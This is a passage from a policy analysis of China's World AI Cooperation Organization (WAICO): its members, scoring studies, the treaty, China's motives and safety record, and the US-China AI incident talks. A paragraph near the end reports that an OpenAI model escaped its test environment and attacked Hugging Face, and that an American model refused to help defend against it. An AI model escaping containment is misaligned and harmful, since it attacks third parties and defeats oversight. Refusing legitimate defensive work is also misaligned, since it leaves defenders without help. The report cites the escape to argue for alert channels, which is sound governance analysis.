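| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
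| Americas (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The group extends beyond China's close political partners. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have substantial ties with the West, and seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have joined. Zambia, which launched the UN Group of Friends on AI capacity-building with China in 2024, was among the first to sign.

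The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Israel, India or any member of the European Union. Also absent are Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have invested heavily in AI and often work with both Washington and Beijing. WAICO therefore includes only one of the two countries that lead in frontier AI, and any agreement it reached on the most capable models would leave out the companies that build the strongest ones.

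The 37 members have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 40 per cent, according to recent UN estimates. They also have a little over 40 per cent of the world's land, excluding Antarctica. A Chinese science-exchange centre, cited by SESEC, estimates both shares at nearly half, which is too high. China alone has more than two fifths of the members' population, and the other 36 together have about 23 per cent of the world's people. If India had joined, the members' share of the world's population would have been nearly 60 per cent. The 37 are just under a fifth of the 197 states that the centre counts.

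### Where WAICO sits among other bodies

The most systematic study of the design came out in June 2026, a month before the signing. Guey and colleagues, whose index put the UN between the 2023 Initiative and Bletchley, also coded how each text or body admits members and how much machinery it has. They assessed WAICO as China had proposed it. The index uses marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 on five of the seven families of principles they coded:

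orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO and a statement by the BRICS countries tied for the highest score in the set, +2.0. The EU AI Act had the lowest, −2.0.

The zero point on this scale is misleading because the formula adds three families and subtracts two. Scores can range from −2 to +3, and a text with half marks on all five families scores +0.5, while one with full marks on all five scores +1. A score of zero, which the UN's Panel and Dialogue received, therefore leans slightly towards rights and safety. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scored +1.0, the same as a text with full marks on all five.

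Averaging each side before subtracting would remove the tilt, so that a balanced text scored zero on a scale from −1 to +1. WAICO would then score between +0.5 and about +0.67, depending on the individual marks behind its +2.0, and would still be on the sovereignty-and-development side. A text can score high and still address safety. A body with full marks on all three positive families and on safety, but none on rights, would also score +2.0.

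Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be open to any state, apply no test of political values, and focus on development. They found that none of the established bodies they studied has all three features. For example, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), launched in 2020, expects its members to share a commitment to human rights and democratic values.

One objection is that the gap appears only because the study left out bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with near-universal membership that has long worked on the digital divide. The researchers reply that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general AI rule-maker, and that such bodies do not follow WAICO's "value-neutral" approach to membership. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because any UN member state can join the ITU regardless of its politics. WAICO is new more because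 it is a general AI organisation centred on development than because of its open membership.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that the organisation would attract mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, set no political condition for entry, and share few members with GPAI. Judging by the membership list, all three predictions have held up so far. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations, while Malaysia is an invited member of GPAI. These were fairly safe predictions, though, since China was recruiting mainly in the Global South and GPAI has few members there.

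### What the treaty has settled

The same study gave WAICO 1 point out of 5 for formalization, its measure of how much of an institution exists. Only the 2023 Initiative and the BRICS statement scored as low. An institution earns a point for each of five features, and the treaty changes the result considerably:

| Feature | Position after the signing | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | States have signed the agreement, and Russia has published a text | 1 |
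| Secretariat | The treaty creates one | 1 |
| Budget | No figure or funding rule in the official summaries | 0 |
| Voting rules | One vote each, by consensus or else two thirds | 1 |
| Defined membership | Open to states, with 38 founding members | 1 |

That gives WAICO 4 out of 5, the same score the study gave GPAI and the Council of Europe's AI convention. A funding clause in the treaty would arguably add the fifth point. SESEC described WAICO's leadership as still undecided after the signing, so a stricter reader might withhold the point for the Secretariat until it has staff. That would lower the score to 3, but the June score would still be out of date.

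The new score is also relevant to criticism made before the signing. In May 2026, Arindrajit Basu's *China's pivot on global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questioned a design whose functions were still undefined. Guey and colleagues cite Basu and an editorial in *Nature* on three unanswered questions: who pays, who decides, and how an organisation open to everyone could make effective rules.

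The treaty fully answers the second question, at least on paper. It also makes the functions clearer, although "matching supply with demand" could mean anything from a website to a large lending programme. Basu's criticism about funding still applies until China or the Council publishes a budget.

Openness and effective rules are harder to reconcile, and a treaty probably could not have settled that in advance. The two-thirds vote lets members act when a few object, which consensus alone would not allow. But WAICO admits any state and apparently cannot compel any of them, so members will find it easier to agree on training courses than on limits for powerful models. Guey and colleagues expected something similar when they called WAICO "a caucus with an address", a place where developing countries could agree on a common position and take it to larger forums.

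## Do China's initiatives advance AI safety, Chinese influence or both?

China's initiatives do some of both, but unevenly. China has set up specific programmes for influence and development. On safety, it has made strong statements but done little joint work with other governments.

China's motives are harder to establish, and observers explain them in three main ways. Some think China wants to write the rules for AI and spread its own technology. Others think it is responding to real demand from countries that other forums leave out. A smaller group, which has grown since July 2026, thinks China also wants international cooperation on dangerous AI.

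### Three explanations of China's motives

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China puts influence first. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the 2026 WAIC, Schaefer describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over governance and a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its models, chips and software. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes a more political argument in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Caster argues that WAICO does not need to replace any existing body, because it can train officials and set technical standards until state control of information looks normal, and its members can then promote that approach in more influential forums.

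Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives more weight to other countries' demand for what China offers. Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory, and their leaders worry about being shut out of an economy built on AI. But Costigan also questions China's promises, and doubts that Beijing would ever support Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, provides some independent evidence of this demand. It drew more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity-building.

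Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

These explanations are compatible. A government that needs training has little reason to refuse it just because the supplier also hopes to win customers. Promoting safety can also increase China's influence, since Lu argues partly that China cannot lead credibly while ignoring other countries' fears. China may not have a single motive, because its economic planners want growth, its internet regulator wants control and its diplomats want votes. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society concludes that WAICO is intended to rival the UN but in substance complements it.

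Still, the three motives would lead to different behaviour in some situations:

| Motive | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over rules and markets | Training or computing tied to Chinese products | Projects that use rival suppliers, or China accepting defeat in a Council vote |
| Meeting demand | Members proposing projects and paying for part of them | Empty training places, or programmes that end once a country has joined |
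| Cooperation on dangerous AI | Shared test results, incident reports, limits that slow Chinese companies | Safety promises that never cost a Chinese developer anything |

Most of this evidence does not exist yet, because WAICO is not fully operating.

### Xi's speech and the training pledge

Xi Jinping opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, giving the keynote for the first time. The official English translation, Xi's *Full text* (2026), contains points that fit all three explanations. He called for open-source AI and shared innovation, systems that stay under human control, respect for different civilisations, and an early agreement on a global framework. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a criticism of American limits on chip sales.

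The main new offer was 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years. Shared equally among roughly 130 countries, that is seven or eight places a year for each. This could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it is far too little to build a national industry. Xi did not say how long the courses would last, what they would cover or whether they would use Chinese systems. The content will matter a lot, because a course on testing any model serves a different purpose from one on installing a Chinese model.

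Xi also promised that China would develop AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. MAZU may be the clearest case of an initiative promoting both development and Chinese influence. Better storm warnings save lives, and adopting MAZU places a Chinese system inside another country's public services.

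Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, suspects that WAICO largely repackages work China already does country by country. She adds that its main benefit to China may be a standing group of supporters at the UN. If so, Chinese standards would spread more through installed systems than through anything WAICO writes.

Member governments have praised the plans, but mostly in accounts written by China, the host. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) records that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand "echoed" Xi's proposals and spoke of narrowing the gap between North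 and South. Despite this praise, Thailand was not among WAICO's 29 original signatories.

### Open-weight models and the draft export controls

China's most persuasive offer may be its models. Just before the conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that in August the model ranked third on one independent index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, and cost much less to run than the leading American systems. The institute doubts that Beijing's push on governance would achieve much without models this good.

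Chatham House cites nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) gives more than 10 billion for all Chinese open-source models. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't measure the number of users, and one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times.

Schaefer thinks cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. This is only partly convincing, because dependence is more likely to come from updates, hosting, chips and trained staff than from the models themselves. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on suitable hardware whatever Beijing later decides, whereas an American company can cut off access to a closed model overnight.

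Openness also has drawbacks for China. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, points out that companies cannot charge much for a model everyone can copy, so Chinese developers may lack the money to keep competing. Open release also creates safety risks, because nobody can recall published weights and users can strip out the safeguards.

Reuters and the *Financial Times* first reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced models. In Shanghai, however, Graylin heard heads of laboratories say they faced no government pressure to stop releasing their model weights openly.

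On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

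The exemption means that countries already using Kimi K3 or Qwen can keep using them. Their access to the next generation of models is less certain, because a model's weights are not public until its developer releases them, and the ministry could treat that release as an export. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Xi's complaint three months earlier about stretching national security.

The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Its licensing decisions will reveal more about its motives than the draft does. Refusing a release because tests found dangerous capabilities would suggest concern about safety, but if it turns away buyers from particular countries, that would suggest it wants leverage or fears losing know-how.

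### China's statements and actions on safety

In its 2022 review of China-related work on AI safety and governance, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours treated China's participation as relevant to catastrophic risk because China is one of the few countries likely to build the most advanced systems. It also argued that poor coordination between China and the United States could lead to a race in which both take less care.

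Xi's speech was the strongest statement on AI safety by a Chinese leader so far. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end of the Chinese original, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), he also called for timely measures against *shikong* (失控), or loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, believes this was Xi's first known use of the term for AI specifically.

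What Xi meant by control is less clear. Arcesati notes that the Chinese word for "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House interprets human control in China as control by Communist Party bodies. But Arcesati finds one hint of a more technical concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and secondary risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

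Two contributors to the same Asia Society report left Shanghai with different impressions. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Graylin found that most laboratories treat safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators still think mainly about information control. Graylin's contacts showed little interest in loss of control, so Graylin expects more progress on preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Both accounts can be right, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, while Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators.

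Regulators may be changing too. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, writes that their work is gradually widening. The Cyberspace Administration already requires companies to register models and test them before release, mainly for political content. In 2025, two bodies under it published a framework that devotes significant space to extreme risks, including loss of human control. The framework now guides work on new technical standards. This goes beyond rhetoric, but standards affect safety only if developers have to meet them.

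China's closest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a research network, which is more accurate than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in talks abroad and advise the government at home. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself.

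The association's origin helps to explain this. The United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes for November 2024. According to Sheehan, outside experts told the Chinese that they would need an institute to be considered for an invitation. Several government bodies competed to control it, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations. Sheehan was told that the association comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, and cannot tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

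Some of those members do test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which compares Chinese and foreign models on hundreds of benchmarks. Singer and colleagues report that member organisations have also checked whether models could help users make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of such tests is sometimes unclear. Triolo sees the Shanghai laboratory as perhaps China's most capable evaluator, but notes that it builds competing models and that there is little public evidence it can demand access to a company's model before release.

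Testing with foreign governments is much rarer. China was not a founding member of the 2024 network, whose members have since run joint tests, and there is little public evidence that a Chinese body has done the same with a foreign state institute. Researchers meet and compare methods, which is useful but falls short of a shared evaluation, in which both sides run the same tests and disclose the results.

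Limits on AI development are further off. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and proposed testing and emergency response in the 2025 Action Plan, but none of its global proposals specifies a capability at which developers must stop. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls harm safety by leaving them less computing power for tests. The argument may have some merit, but their companies also want the chips.

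### How other governments have responded

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave WAICO valuable support by attending both the signing and the conference. Xinhua quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Guterres had institutional reasons to be friendly, because the UN has been promoting its own Global Fund for AI and could use Chinese help with the skills, data and affordable computing it covers.

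European analysts are less enthusiastic. Caster calls Serbia's signature a wake-up call for Europe because it gives early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based rules. But Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing, since some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

India has not joined either. The Indian magazine *Outlook Business* portrayed China's original proposal as a counter to Western dominance, and the Indian legal scholar Arindrajit Basu criticised the design before the signing. These are the views of a magazine and a scholar, and India may have stayed out as much because of its rivalry with China as because of any detail of the treaty.

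The most hostile reported response is a draft American letter that may never have been sent. Reuters reported on 15 August 2026 that it had seen the undated State Department draft, addressed to the 35 signatories of an American "AI Opportunity Statement" (carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). About two dozen countries also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI models and critical minerals. The draft says that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. An unnamed official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways", though the draft does not mention China.

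Reuters could not find out when the State Department planned to send the letter or whether it would change the text first. There appears to be no later report that it was sent. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both camps. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to belong to both. Its choice to join both is better evidence of what a middle-sized country wants than speeches in Shanghai are. Kazakhstan apparently wants investment and technology from both sides, and would lose one side's if forced to choose.

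### The official talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held one round of AI talks in 2024. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi announced a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US side, told Axios before the September session that the US government was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), it would let either country flag AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not immediately accepted.

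Accounts differ on whether Trump and Xi reached an AI agreement when they met in Washington later that week. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, they agreed to set up the channel and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with another exchange by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. These accounts can both be true if the leaders agreed in principle but signed nothing.

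China's Ministry of Commerce was more reserved. On 24 September its spokesperson confirmed that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The published summary does not mention an incident channel.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still due that month, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there was no clear public sign that the November session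 had taken place.

Even so, these talks could secure warnings from Washington about dangerous American models, which WAICO cannot do because it does not include the United States. In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its defence after an American model refused to help. An alert channel could let one government warn the other about an event like this while there was still time to act.

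WAICO can train officials and give smaller countries a say in shared standards, neither of which Bessent's talks are designed to do. It might also help members agree on what counts as an AI incident, although a definition agreed without the United States would be of limited use for the most capable models.

The people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep its word. As a precedent, Graylin suggests the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries. An AI version could start with a shared list of incident types, a reporting form and a threshold for calling the other side, though neither government has published any of these.
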